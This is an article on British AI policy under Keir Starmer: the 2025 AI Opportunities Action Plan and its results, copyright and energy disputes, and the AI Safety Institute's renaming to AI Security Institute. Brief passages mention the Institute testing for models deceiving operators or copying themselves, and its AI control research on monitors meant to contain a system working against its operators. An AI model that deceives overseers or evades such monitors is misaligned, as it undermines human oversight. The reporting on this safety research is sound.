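# Keir Starmer's AI policy: growth first, and the change from AI safety to AI security

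## What Starmer inherited from Sunak and what Labour had promised

Keir Starmer led the Labour Party to victory in the British general election of July 2024 and was Prime Minister from 5 July 2024 to 20 July 2026. His government treated artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a source of economic growth. In January 2025 it adopted a 50-point plan for building data centres and spreading AI through the economy and public services. The following month it declined to sign the leaders' declaration at an AI summit in Paris, and it renamed the AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests advanced AI models, the AI Security Institute. Labour had promised a law to bind the developers of the most powerful models, but Starmer's ministers never introduced one.

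The size of this change depends on whether the starting point is the record of Starmer's Conservative predecessor, Rishi Sunak, or the promises Labour made while Sunak was in office.

### Sunak and frontier risk

British officials use the term frontier AI for the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. On 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted a summit on these models, Sunak described the harms that worried him in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He said AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build, and criminals could use it for cyber-attacks and fraud. The most extreme harm he described was loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. He said this was nothing to be "losing sleep over" and that some experts think it will never happen. He still argued for acting, because the consequences would be very serious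 if it did happen and many of the companies building the technology were giving the same warning.

Sunak also objected that developers were the only ones testing their models, and he did not want to rely on them "marking their own homework". He had already put £100 million into a government taskforce, which had been at work since April 2023, according to the OECD. He now announced the AI Safety Institute (AISI, or simply the Institute), which took over the taskforce's safety research and testing. Markson reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (2023) that the taskforce's other two jobs, finding uses for AI in the public sector and building up British AI capability, stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry in charge of AI policy. Sunak's government therefore had separate teams for testing AI and promoting it.

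The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists four things the new body would test for:

- whether a model could help someone do harm, for instance with cyber-crime, biology, chemistry or disinformation;
- effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions;
- how well a model's safeguards stand up to deliberate attack;
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or copying itself without help.

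Ministers added that "Both AI safety and security are in scope", which is relevant to the later argument over renaming the Institute.

The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration was not binding, but governments resolved to build a shared body of evidence and to write policies suited to their own circumstances. Although it was the high point of the focus on frontier risk, the declaration also covered bias, privacy and the benefits of a "pro-innovation" approach.

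Sunak also wanted AI to bring growth. In the same October speech, he promised almost a billion pounds for a supercomputer and argued that a reputation for safe AI would draw jobs and investment to Britain. Starmer inherited this economic case for AI and gave it a higher priority.

### Testing by agreement

The Institute could examine a model only if the developer let it. On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group, without China, agreed to work together on testing models before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the group's members as ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The agreement was a statement of intent, with no penalty for breaking it. In the Institute's founding paper, the UK government said the Institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe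 and would not be responsible for decisions to release one.

Within six months, three of the four major developers had failed to give the British testers early access to their newest models, according to press reports cited in *Safety first?* (2024) by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London. When the testers did get access, they could usually only send a model questions and read its answers, without seeing its training data. The institute compared this to testing a drug to the manufacturer's own standards with no power to refuse approval. It asked for a law that would compel access and let the state block a release.

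The comparison is limited because drug regulators know roughly how patients will use a medicine, whereas a general-purpose model can end up in almost any product. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that tests on a bare model reveal little about the safety of what others build on it, and blocking powers are worth less if the tests behind them are weak. The point about access holds however good the tests are, though, and access was still a problem after both Sunak and Starmer had left office. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that, a week before Starmer left, the Ada Lovelace Institute credited AISI with world-class technical capacity but found it still "reliant on voluntary company cooperation". That September, Anthropic reportedly withheld its Claude Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers before release while giving access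 to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the British testers out.

Sunak had chosen not to "rush to regulate" AI, asking in October 2023 how anyone could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". Under his government's general approach, set out in a March 2023 white paper, existing regulators would apply five broad principles, each in its own field.

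By February 2024 that position had softened. In the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), ministers still called voluntary measures right for the time being, but they accepted that AI "will ultimately require legislative action in every country". They also explained why separate regulators struggle with the most capable models. One model may be used in both healthcare and recruitment products, so a single flaw can cause harm in both, and no regulator is responsible for the model itself. Ministers therefore made a case for "targeted binding requirements on the small number of organisations" that develop such models. They set no date, saying Britain would legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do".

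### Labour's promise of binding rules

Labour complained that this was too slow. At London Tech Week in June 2023 Starmer, then leader of the opposition, called for "an overarching regulatory framework of some sort" backed by an act of Parliament. "I think foundation AI needs regulation," he said, meaning the large models on which other products run. Morrison (2023), in *Keir Starmer wants to “speed up” pace of AI regulation*, noted that this could extend to licensing developers. Starmer held this position up to the election. In a news clip from May 2024, he was still asking for "overarching regulation" (Covellm, 2024).

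Starmer's reasons differed from Sunak's. At Tech Week he warned mostly about the economy, saying that AI would affect jobs within 12 to 18 months and that the government had no framework ready for it. He also raised misinformation. Asked about a *Terminator*-style threat, he replied, "I tend to be much more grounded than that", according to The Independent's *Starmer says UK needs to be prepared for ‘rapid change’ with AI*. By contrast, Sunak's science secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that November that loss of control was the risk that most concerned her.

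Peter Kyle, who spoke for Labour on science and technology, turned the general demand into detailed proposals that were close to a bill. During the Bletchley summit he promised to "urgently introduce binding regulation" of the few companies at the frontier. Developers would have to report plans to train models beyond certain capabilities, submit to safety testing under independent oversight, and protect their information securely, according to Morning Star's *Labour pledges to strictly regulate AI technology* (2023). Kyle did mention a frontier risk, that AI could help terrorists build weapons, alongside misinformation and interference in elections. In February 2024 he told the BBC that Labour would replace the voluntary agreements with a "statutory code". In an interview that TIME later quoted, he said a Labour government would "compel by law" the handing over of test results.

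Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election kept the principle of binding regulation but dropped the detail. It promised to keep the development and use of AI safe by "introducing binding regulation on the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. This promise appears in the manifesto's chapter on the economy, *Kickstart economic growth*, after promises to clear planning barriers to data centres and to set up an office that would speed up regulators' approvals. Labour thus presented growth and regulation of frontier AI as parts of one programme, and gave no hint that one might have to wait for the other.

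Within two weeks of the election the wording had loosened again. Starmer told reporters after a NATO summit that AI needed "a regulated framework", which Krupa (2024), in *AI needs 'regulated framework,' new UK prime minister says*, read as a sign of early legislation. The government's opportunity to announce it was the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, in which the monarch reads out the government's planned laws. In the speech, the government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to put duties on the developers of the most powerful AI models (UK government, *The King's Speech 2024*, 2024). The official text gives the titles of planned bills in square brackets after the relevant measures, but there is no title after the sentence on AI.

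Nover reported in *From Sunak to Starmer* that ministers had pulled an AI bill from the King's Speech at the last minute without saying why. The law firm Osborne Clarke's briefing, *What did the UK King's Speech contain for business?*, mentions only press speculation that a bill was coming. Either way, the wording had changed from "introducing" to "seek to establish", and ministers had made no commitment on timing.

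Starmer's record can be judged against Sunak's and against Labour's own promises. The first comparison is about emphasis, meaning how much his ministers said and did about weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control, and the second is about law. If his government had passed a frontier AI bill but never mentioned loss of control, it would have gone further than Sunak on law but not on emphasis. If it kept the Institute testing, talked about growth and passed nothing, it would have preserved much of what Sunak built but broken Labour's pledge. The parties also differed less on law than the campaign made it seem. By February 2024 both accepted binding rules for a few developers in principle, and Labour offered to write them soon.

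### The first months in office

Starmer made Kyle, who had promised the statutory code, the science and technology secretary in charge of DSIT. On 26 July 2024, nine days after the King's Speech, Kyle announced that he had commissioned Matt Clifford to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan. Clifford was a technology entrepreneur who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state research funder. Under his terms of reference, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), he was to propose a route to "capture the opportunities of AI to enhance growth and productivity". DSIT also set up an AI Opportunities Unit to carry out the proposals. By the end of July, work had begun on the manifesto's growth promises, but the promised law still had no title.

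The Labour government initially cut planned technology funding. In August it shelved £1.3 billion that the Conservatives had announced less than a year before. The BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reports that £800 million of this was for a very large supercomputer at Edinburgh University and £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, a scheme that pays for compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. A further £300 million for the same scheme survived because the government had already distributed it, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*.

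Kyle denied having cancelled the Edinburgh machine. He told a parliamentary committee that it "did not exist in the first place" because the Conservatives had never allocated funds to it, and Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reports his annoyance at having to answer for it. He may well have been right about the accounting, but Sunak's ministers had written in February 2024 of "committing over £1.5 billion" to public supercomputers, and researchers could reasonably have believed them. The new government could also have found the money itself, and that summer it chose not to. The episode is poor evidence of a turn away from frontier risk, since none of the £1.3 billion was for the Institute. It does show that in the summer of 2024 the government still put the Treasury's limits ahead of AI, even when AI was meant to bring growth.

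As Secretary of State, Kyle was formally responsible for most of the decisions that followed. Clifford could only make recommendations to him, and the government published its own response. Clifford later became the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser, leading a team across Downing Street and DSIT. Starmer set the priority, and Kyle called the plan "a top priority for the Prime Minister" when he presented it to Parliament. His statement, the UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025), gives safety one short sentence, "We have led the world on AI safety", before turning to opportunity. Liz Kendall succeeded Kyle in September 2025 and inherited a policy he had largely set. In June 2026, *Liz Kendall's speech to London Tech Week* still described Britain as "uniquely placed to thrive and prosper in the age of AI".

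### Chronology of the premiership

- 5 July 2024: Starmer became Prime Minister and appointed Kyle.
- 17 July 2024: the King's Speech promised legislation on the most powerful models but named no bill.
- 26 July 2024: Kyle announced Clifford's Action Plan.
- August 2024: the government shelved the £1.3 billion for computing.
- 13 January 2025: Kyle published the Action Plan and the government's response.
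- February 2025: Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration and, days later, renamed the Institute. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, took the two decisions together as a move towards the position of the new Trump administration in Washington.
- September 2025: Kendall replaced Kyle.
- 22 June 2026: Starmer announced his resignation, conceding that Labour MPs no longer backed him, and promised an "orderly handover of power", as the Irish Examiner's *Andy Burnham sworn in as Labour MP as Starmer resigns* (2026) reports.
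- 20 July 2026: Starmer left office and Andy Burnham, also of the Labour Party, succeeded him. Lawless (2026), in *Andy Burnham becomes the UK's seventh prime minister in a decade*, lists the achievements Starmer cited at his last Prime Minister's Questions, among them support for Ukraine, workers' rights and defence spending. AI is not on the list.

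## The January 2025 plan for growth through AI and what it delivered

Starmer gave his fullest account of why AI mattered to his government on 13 January 2025, the day it published Clifford's Action Plan. *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Starmer, 2025) begins with the story of a prison officer whose doctors had used AI to find the blood clot causing her stroke. He argued that AI was already useful to ordinary people and that the state should spread it.

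Starmer addressed safety before growth. He said Sunak's government had been "right" to set up the Institute and that his own would build on it, but he wanted the state to do more than safety work: "We shouldn't just focus on safety and leave the rest to the market". The criticism was a little unfair to Sunak, who had also promised the supercomputer that Starmer's ministers shelved.

Next he described AI as a race. He said some countries would make breakthroughs and export them while others would have to buy them, so Britain had to choose whether to be an "AI maker or AI taker". Investors and researchers were already deciding where to settle, and Britain could lose them if it delayed. Countries without an AI industry would also have little say over the values built into the technology. Starmer concluded that government could not stay neutral and had to offer companies planning permission,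 grid connections, data and compute. He told frontier developers that Britain wanted to be "the best state partner for you anywhere in the world".

On regulation, Starmer said, "We will test and understand AI before we regulate it", so that any rules would be proportionate and based on science. This was close to Sunak's reason for not rushing to regulate, but it departed from Labour's manifesto, published seven months earlier. Starmer did not say how much understanding would be enough, or when he expected to have it.

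The best-known line of the day, that the plan "mainlines AI into the veins" of the nation, comes from the government's press release and is missing from the published transcript of Starmer's speech. City AM's *'Ambition and delivery are not aligned'* (2026) has Starmer promising to "mainline AI into the veins" of the economy, and many other outlets also attributed the phrase to him. It is good evidence of how Downing Street wanted to sell the plan, but not of what Starmer said in the speech.

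### How the plan was meant to work

Clifford's 50 recommendations, which the UK government published as an independent report, fall into three parts. The first covers foundations: compute, data, skills and regulation. The second is about getting public services and businesses to use AI, and the third is about building British companies at the frontier.

Clifford justified the spending as an "asymmetric bet", in which investing too little was riskier than investing too much. He argued that if AI progress slowed, Britain would still gain from using existing systems and from having better infrastructure. If progress continued, a stake in advanced AI would let Britain help shape it rather than leave the decisions to be "made entirely outside our borders".

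Clifford's argument is reasonable but has two weak points. He treats the cost of a slowdown as small, although data centres built for demand that never came would be expensive mistakes. He also assumes that a stake brings influence, including over safety, but this depends on the size of the stake. He did not consider Sunak's worry that rapid progress could itself be the danger.

The best-known target was to expand the state's AI Research Resource at least twentyfold by 2030. Clifford expected each pound spent on chips to buy eight times as much computing by then, so twenty times the capacity would need only about two and a half times the spending on hardware. The target was modest by industry standards. According to the plan, developers trained the frontier models of 2024 with 10,000 times as much computing power as those of 2019, and Clifford thought similar growth likely by 2029. Public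 machines could therefore support research and smaller models but could not match the growth in computing used for frontier models. Clifford said state-controlled compute would "almost certainly be the smallest component" of what Britain used.

Private companies were to build most of the rest, and AI Growth Zones were meant to attract them. The government would pick areas with land and power, often former industrial sites, and speed up planning approval and grid connections for data centres there.

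Clifford proposed a method for public services that he called "Scan > Pilot > Scale". Officials would keep track of what AI could do and match it to their problems, then quickly buy or build systems for small trials. A central team would pay to spread the successful ones beyond the organisation that tried them. Procurement checks would grow with the size of the contract, so a small trial would need less paperwork than a national system.

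The last recommendation was to create a unit, UK Sovereign AI, that would invest in British companies and help them with compute, data and visas. In return, the state would get a share of the profits and some influence over how frontier AI was governed. Clifford wanted an activist state and cited Japan's trade ministry, MITI, and Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s as models.

### Safety in the Action Plan

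TechCrunch reported in February 2025 that the word "safety" did not appear in the document setting out Labour's AI-heavy "Plan for Change". The Plan for Change was Starmer's general programme for government, and the January press release presented AI as part of it. The remark is not true of the Action Plan, though readers could easily assume it was about that document. Clifford uses the word more than a dozen times in the Action Plan, and one of his sub-headings is about "safe and trusted AI".

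Recommendation 23 is the most important of these passages. Clifford asked the government to keep funding and enlarging the Institute so that it could do more research on model testing, the basic science of safety and society's resilience to AI. He noted that it was the first such body to test frontier models before release, and that its work gave Britain influence abroad. He called it "essential to act quickly" and make clear how the state would regulate frontier models. He added that any such rules should give high priority to protecting the Institute's abilities and the trust and cooperation it had built.

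The Institute's dependence on developers' goodwill could be used to argue for or against a law. Developers who resented a law might have stopped giving the Institute access to their models, but a law that compelled access would have made their goodwill matter less.

Clifford was much vaguer about the dangers of AI than Sunak had been. He wrote of protecting citizens from "the most significant risks presented by AI" but did not say what they were. The plan does not discuss biological weapons or loss of control over AI. It treats safety mainly as a British strength, a source of international influence and a way to win the public trust needed for AI adoption.

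### The government's own count

A year later, the UK government said in a review, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On*, that it had met 38 of the 50 recommendations. The table compares the review's main figures with those from the launch. Compute is in exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second.

| | At launch, January 2025 | Review, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
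| Private investment | £14 billion pledged by three companies | £28.2 billion attributed to Growth Zones |
| Jobs | 13,250 expected | more than 15,000 attributed to Growth Zones |
| AI Growth Zones | none designated | five designated |
| Public AI compute | about 2 exaFLOPs | 21 exaFLOPs, with a target of 420 by 2030 |
| Sovereign AI Unit | recommended | up to £500 million, with its main phase due in April 2026 |
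| NHS chest X-rays read with AI help | no figure given | 2.4 million, a third of the total |

The first investment figure is a total for three companies and the second is a total for five places, so they do not show that spending doubled in a year. The totals may also overlap, because Vantage Data Centers, which promised £12 billion of the original £14 billion, has a campus in the South Wales zone. A separate UK government summary uses a third way of counting and gives £68 billion of pledges since January 2025.

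The review describes the zones as "creating more than 15,000 jobs", but many of these were forecasts. Ministers designated the fifth zone, in Lanarkshire, on the day they published the review. Parallel Parliament's *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone and AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) reports that they expected it to bring £8.2 billion in investment and support 3,400 jobs "over the coming years". The totals appear to include Lanarkshire. If so, it accounted for more than a quarter of the investment and over a fifth of the jobs. The review set "bringing AI Growth Zones from designation to delivery" as a future task.

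The government had delivered the compute and the X-rays by January 2026, but both owed a good deal to the previous government. Most of the tenfold rise in compute came from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that Sunak's ministers had funded and that opened in July 2025. The X-rays came through the AI Diagnostic Fund, which Clifford had cited in the plan as an example of what already worked. Labour deserves credit for finishing and extending these schemes. It also added money of its own, including an extra £1 billion for compute that Starmer announced in June 2025, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Starmer opens London Tech Week with £1bn AI boost* (2025). But it is hard to tell from the first year's results whether Clifford's new ideas worked. The X-ray figure also measures use, not how many patients got an earlier or better diagnosis.

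Progress on regulation was slower. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) found that ministers had met only half of the plan's recommendations in that area. They had carried out the first part of recommendation 23 by giving the Institute £240 million in the 2025 spending review. The review did not explain how the government would regulate frontier models, although Clifford had asked the government to clarify this quickly.

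### What outside checks found

The National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament on public spending, concluded in *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026) that DSIT and its research funding agency were "too slow to replace ageing supercomputers". It expected ARCHER2, the national machine in Edinburgh, to close 13 months before its replacement could start. The replacement, which will cost up to £750 million to build and run for five years, succeeds the Edinburgh project that Labour shelved in August 2024. Labour therefore caused some of the delay, though ARCHER2 was also ageing under the Conservatives. ARCHER2 serves general science, so the finding does not contradict the rise in AI compute.

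In March 2025, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee warned that old computer systems and poor data could hold back AI in government. It cited an estimate that 28 per cent of central government systems were out of date. "Scan, Pilot, Scale" could help government buy AI tools faster, but a tool that works in one department's trial may not work on another's old database.

Press investigations concentrated on the private pledges. A Guardian investigation, excerpted in Briefly's *Revealed*, found that one investment of £1.9 billion had no contract in place, and that the site of a promised supercomputer north of London was still a scaffolding yard. The sum and the site match the data-centre company Nscale's pledge, which Starmer had announced in January 2025 as £2 billion. Briefly's *Missing money, shipped chips and a 350,000% profit* reports the government's reply that the figures came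 from the companies and that it had no mechanism to audit them. This admission is serious because ministers had been adding such pledges together and presenting the totals as results.

The job figures have a similar weakness. The campaign group Foxglove (2026) worked with the Financial Times on an analysis disputing them, and called the calculations behind them "shoddy". Data centres need many builders but few permanent staff. Dods Political Intelligence's *Do AI Growth Zones Deliver Locally?* cites a £10 billion campus in Northumberland that should have 400 full-time jobs on site, or one for every £25 million of investment. The government's totals work out at one job for less than £2 million, which suggests they are largely construction work and jobs elsewhere in the local economy.

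By August 2026 there was little evidence that the zones had sped up planning, the one thing the government controlled directly. Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests* reports that North Tyneside granted ten relevant permissions in 2025, up from four in 2024, but many of those projects were under way before the area became a growth zone in September 2025. Nebius became the first company to commit to installing AI computing in the South Wales zone. Large data centres take years to build, so it is too early to call the zones a failure.

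### The source of the £400 billion

Clifford wrote that AI adoption could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. He cited *Google's Impact* (2023), a report that Google, which sells AI, had commissioned from the consultancy Public First. Public First estimated that AI tools "could create over £400 billion in value", equivalent to annual growth of 2.6 per cent. The IET, the engineers' professional body, noted when the report appeared that its estimate left out the jobs and businesses that AI might destroy.

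The government later gave a much lower estimate. In November 2025 a minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, told the House of Lords that AI could add £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the source of the original figure in October 2026. The government's central estimate is now £120 billion, less than a third of the figure in the plan, and Narayan called the estimates "hugely uncertain". An extra £120 billion a year would still be a large gain and worth pursuing, but the suggestion that AI alone could end Britain's stagnation is much harder to defend.

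### Copyright and energy

The most bitter political fight over the plan was about copyright. Recommendation 24 was that ministers reform the rules on text and data mining. This means using computers to copy large numbers of works and find patterns in them, as developers do when they train models. Clifford wanted rules at least as favourable as the European Union's, which let companies mine published works unless the owner objects. Ministers had already proposed something similar in a consultation that opened in December 2024.

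Musicians, writers and publishers objected that this reversed the burden. They argued that companies should ask before using someone's work, and that owners could not enforce an objection without knowing what developers had copied. Clifford had argued that uncertainty over the law was holding back both AI innovation and the creative industries and needed to be "urgently resolved", and that Britain was falling behind the European Union, which had already acted. The House of Lords voted repeatedly in 2025 to make developers disclose the works they used, but the government overturned the votes and promised reports instead. In March 2026 ministers said they no longer had a preferred option. The January review had not mentioned the reform, though it described a pilot marketplace where 12 cultural institutions could license their collections. The question was still unresolved when Starmer left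 office.

Energy was a more practical obstacle, because data centres use a great deal of electricity and British industrial prices are among the highest in the developed world. Ministers offered discounts to Growth Zones in Scotland and the North East, where power is easier to supply, and pointed to new reactors in North Wales that are not yet built. Environmental critics also worried about emissions and water. The plan had recommended action on sustainability without setting limits, and in June 2026 a parliamentary committee was still taking evidence on the question.

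In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, a data-centre project linked to the North East zone. When asked what this meant for the zone, Narayan replied that energy pricing had not changed since the government announced the zone, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Zones* (2026). This is a weak defence, because prices may have been too high from the start.

### Dependence on American companies

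Stargate UK was among the projects announced around the Tech Prosperity Deal, which Starmer and Donald Trump signed in September 2025 during Trump's state visit. The deal was a non-binding memorandum to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power. American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, with Microsoft promising the most. In December 2025 the United States suspended work on the deal because of disagreements over wider trade terms, including Britain's tax on digital services. British officials said talks were continuing. The companies' pledges did not legally depend on the memorandum, but the suspension showed that the United States could use technology as leverage in unrelated disputes.

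Critics saw this as a flaw in the whole approach. Nscale and another data-centre company, CoreWeave, would spend much of the money they had promised on chips from the American company Nvidia. They would install the chips in Britain and rent them out, partly to American technology companies. Britain would get construction work, tax and faster access to computing, but the most valuable parts of the business would stay abroad. By September 2026, the founder of the government's website was warning that the country risked becoming "dangerously dependent" on a few foreign companies (Koopman, 2026, *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI*).

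Kendall accepted part of this in June 2026, pointing out that five companies held 70 per cent of AI compute. But she argued that sovereignty did not mean isolation, and that Britain should build strength in selected areas while working with allies. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) similarly advised the next prime minister to build the national strengths and alliances that give a middle-sized power some leverage.

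This is sensible advice for a country that cannot match American spending, but it depends on Britain having companies large enough to matter. The Sovereign AI Unit had up to £500 million for this, while leading British AI companies had already raised more than £20 billion privately, according to City AM. By the January 2026 review, the unit's largest reported investment was £8 million for a dataset to help drug discovery. In October a watchdog still thought the government "far too cautious" in backing start-ups (Koopman, 2026, *UK tech race at risk from 'far too cautious' government, warns watchdog*). Clifford had bet that a stake would bring influence, but on these numbers the stake was small.

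Some in Starmer's own party shared the worry. In July 2026, according to evidence published by the UK Parliament, the chair of a Commons committee quoted a newspaper report that Burnham's team was "acutely concerned" about a US-centred model and "unfettered tech boosterism".

### Starmer's last London Tech Week speech

Starmer returned to the subject on 8 June 2026, two weeks before he announced his resignation. *Prime Minister's speech at London Tech Week 2026* (Starmer, 2026) starts with a former soap factory in Warrington that was becoming a data centre. He still wanted British companies to lead, but he also spoke of "making sure we are sovereign", a word he had not used in January 2025. He promised to buy about £400 million of specialist AI chips for British start-ups, according to Electronic Specifier's *Prime Minister Sir Keir Starmer talks AI at LTW 2026* (2026). Computer Weekly's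 *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) describes the wider effort that included this purchase.

He said Britain could ignore AI, remove the guardrails completely, or back its companies while making sure that everyone shared the rewards. He rejected removing the guardrails, warning that some communities might be left behind, wealth and power might end up in fewer hands, and children might face a more dangerous world online. To address fears about jobs, he said 1.7 million workers had received AI training in a year and announced an AI "Job Coach" for the unemployed. Electronic Specifier's summary of the speech mentions no warning about weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of control.

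Rommen (2026) reports that Starmer threatened technology companies with legislation within months unless they introduced controls on devices to stop children sending or receiving nude images. He had raised similar risks at the same event in 2023, as leader of the opposition.

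## How the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025, a month after Starmer's government published the Action Plan and three days after the Paris summit, Peter Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He also narrowed its remit, the official list of subjects it was to study, but said that its work would stay the same. People who disagreed about the change were often considering different parts of it, since a public body can be renamed without its researchers changing what they do.

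### What Kyle announced

In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers said the new name would reflect a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Their examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team at the Institute would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, partly on stopping people from using AI to make images of child abuse. The Institute would also work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the Ministry of Defence, and with the National Cyber Security Centre and other security bodies. Ministers said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

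In the same announcement, Kyle said the Institute's work "won't change", but that "this renewed focus" would protect citizens from people who used AI against them. The work could stay the same under a renewed focus only if the Institute had never done much on bias. Ian Hogarth, its chair, took roughly that view, saying its focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle repeated the point on 24 February in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), saying the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on".

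Hogarth was right about most of the Institute's founding paper, but one of the paper's four areas was effects on society. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Sunak as wanting the Institute to examine everything "from social harms like bias and misinformation, through to the most extreme risks". Meyer adds that the Institute had invited grant applications on social harms. So Kyle did shrink the remit, even if the researchers had spent most of their time on other things.

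Kyle (2025) gave more detail in a letter, also dated 24 February, to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He told her that the change brought the Institute "into line with public expectations", though he cited no survey. He also strengthened one part of the Institute's job, instructing it to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Anyone can download and run an open model, so its developer cannot recall it if a later test finds a problem.

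### Bias and harms to society

The exclusion of bias drew the most criticism. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* (Say) quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who was "deeply concerned" that ministers had "explicitly cut out" any attention to it. He said there was still a need to understand how AI affects inequality, jobs and the environment. He also thought the narrower remit was "out of step with what the public wants and expects". Kyle had claimed the opposite, and neither man cited a survey. The Independent reports that Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. That would damage Kyle's plan, which depended on people being willing to use AI.

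Kyle replied in the letter to Onwurah that other parts of his department dealt with bias. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop ways to reduce discrimination by AI, and a programme on AI assurance, which covers checks that organisations are adopting AI safely. This answers only part of the objection. Such schemes might help an employer fix a biased recruitment tool, but they don't replace testing the general-purpose model the tool is built on, and the Institute was the body with access to those models.

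Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, found that the Institute's public materials had also changed, replacing "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" and dropping references to "unequal outcomes". Research on impacts can cover harm from a system that works as its makers intended, while "resilience" suggests protecting society against attacks and shocks. Rachovitsa also thought that the Institute's new research agenda left little room even for resilience or AI's influence on people.

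The AI Security Institute continued some research on AI's social effects under its new remit. In June 2026 it published RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when someone asks. RealityTest bases its questions on how real users probe a system's identity, and tests systems in five languages, in both text and speech. The Institute filed the work under "Human Influence". This work goes beyond a narrow reading of security, because a system that passes for a person can deceive someone without any criminal being involved. The clearest loss was research on bias and discrimination, which ministers had excluded by name.

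Some critics thought Kyle had changed too little. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours faster adoption of AI, called the new name a missed opportunity. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (Bhatti), she proposed an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI instead of concentrating on "narrow AI risk".

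### Loss of control

Groups that worked on AI safety worried that a focus on security would neglect harms with no attacker. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) on the day of Kyle's speech. It distinguished safety, the prevention of harm in general, from security, which usually implies an attacker. All the harms on Kyle's list had a clear perpetrator, but an AI system that malfunctioned while running a power grid or trading in financial markets might cause harm without one. The group compared focusing only on misuse to worrying about who is flying an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe.

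It cared much less about the name and told American politicians not to waste time debating it. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, agreed. "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on," he said in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* (MacKenzie).

The Center for AI Policy had good reason to worry on the day of the Munich announcement, which does not mention loss of control. Meyer concluded that the Institute no longer appeared to be working on it. Kyle raised the risk ten days later in his letter, which cites the International AI Safety Report, the work of about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks will come "from the models themselves" as well as from criminals. "We cannot afford to ignore them," he wrote, but he did not explain why he had left this out in Munich.

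In March 2025 the Institute opened its first grant fund under the new name, worth £5 million, with up to £200,000 for each project. Hogarth listed "ensuring human oversight over autonomous systems" among the fund's purposes, according to SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*.

*Reflections on AISI*, written in 2026 by the Institute's departing chief scientist, is the fullest account of what happened inside. One line of research was AI control, which looks for ways to keep an AI system from doing harm even if it is working against the people running it. No developer had such defences when the Institute began this research, so one team of its researchers simulated them and another attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors as defences of this kind. The chief scientist's own work also moved towards catastrophic risk and alignment, the problem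 of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The chief scientist is a sympathetic source, who calls the Institute a "favourite job" and is looking for a successor. But the account is specific about the research, which makes it hard to believe that the Institute had given up on loss of control.

### Washington and the Ministry of Defence

Many observers linked the change to the Trump administration. Axios reported the new name before Kyle announced it and connected it with the administration's plans to move away from safety as a primary goal. Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris that week, and Kyle told Axios that AI was a technology to "supercharge, not suppress". In his statement to Parliament, Kyle also praised American companies for having "led the way in taking security risks seriously".

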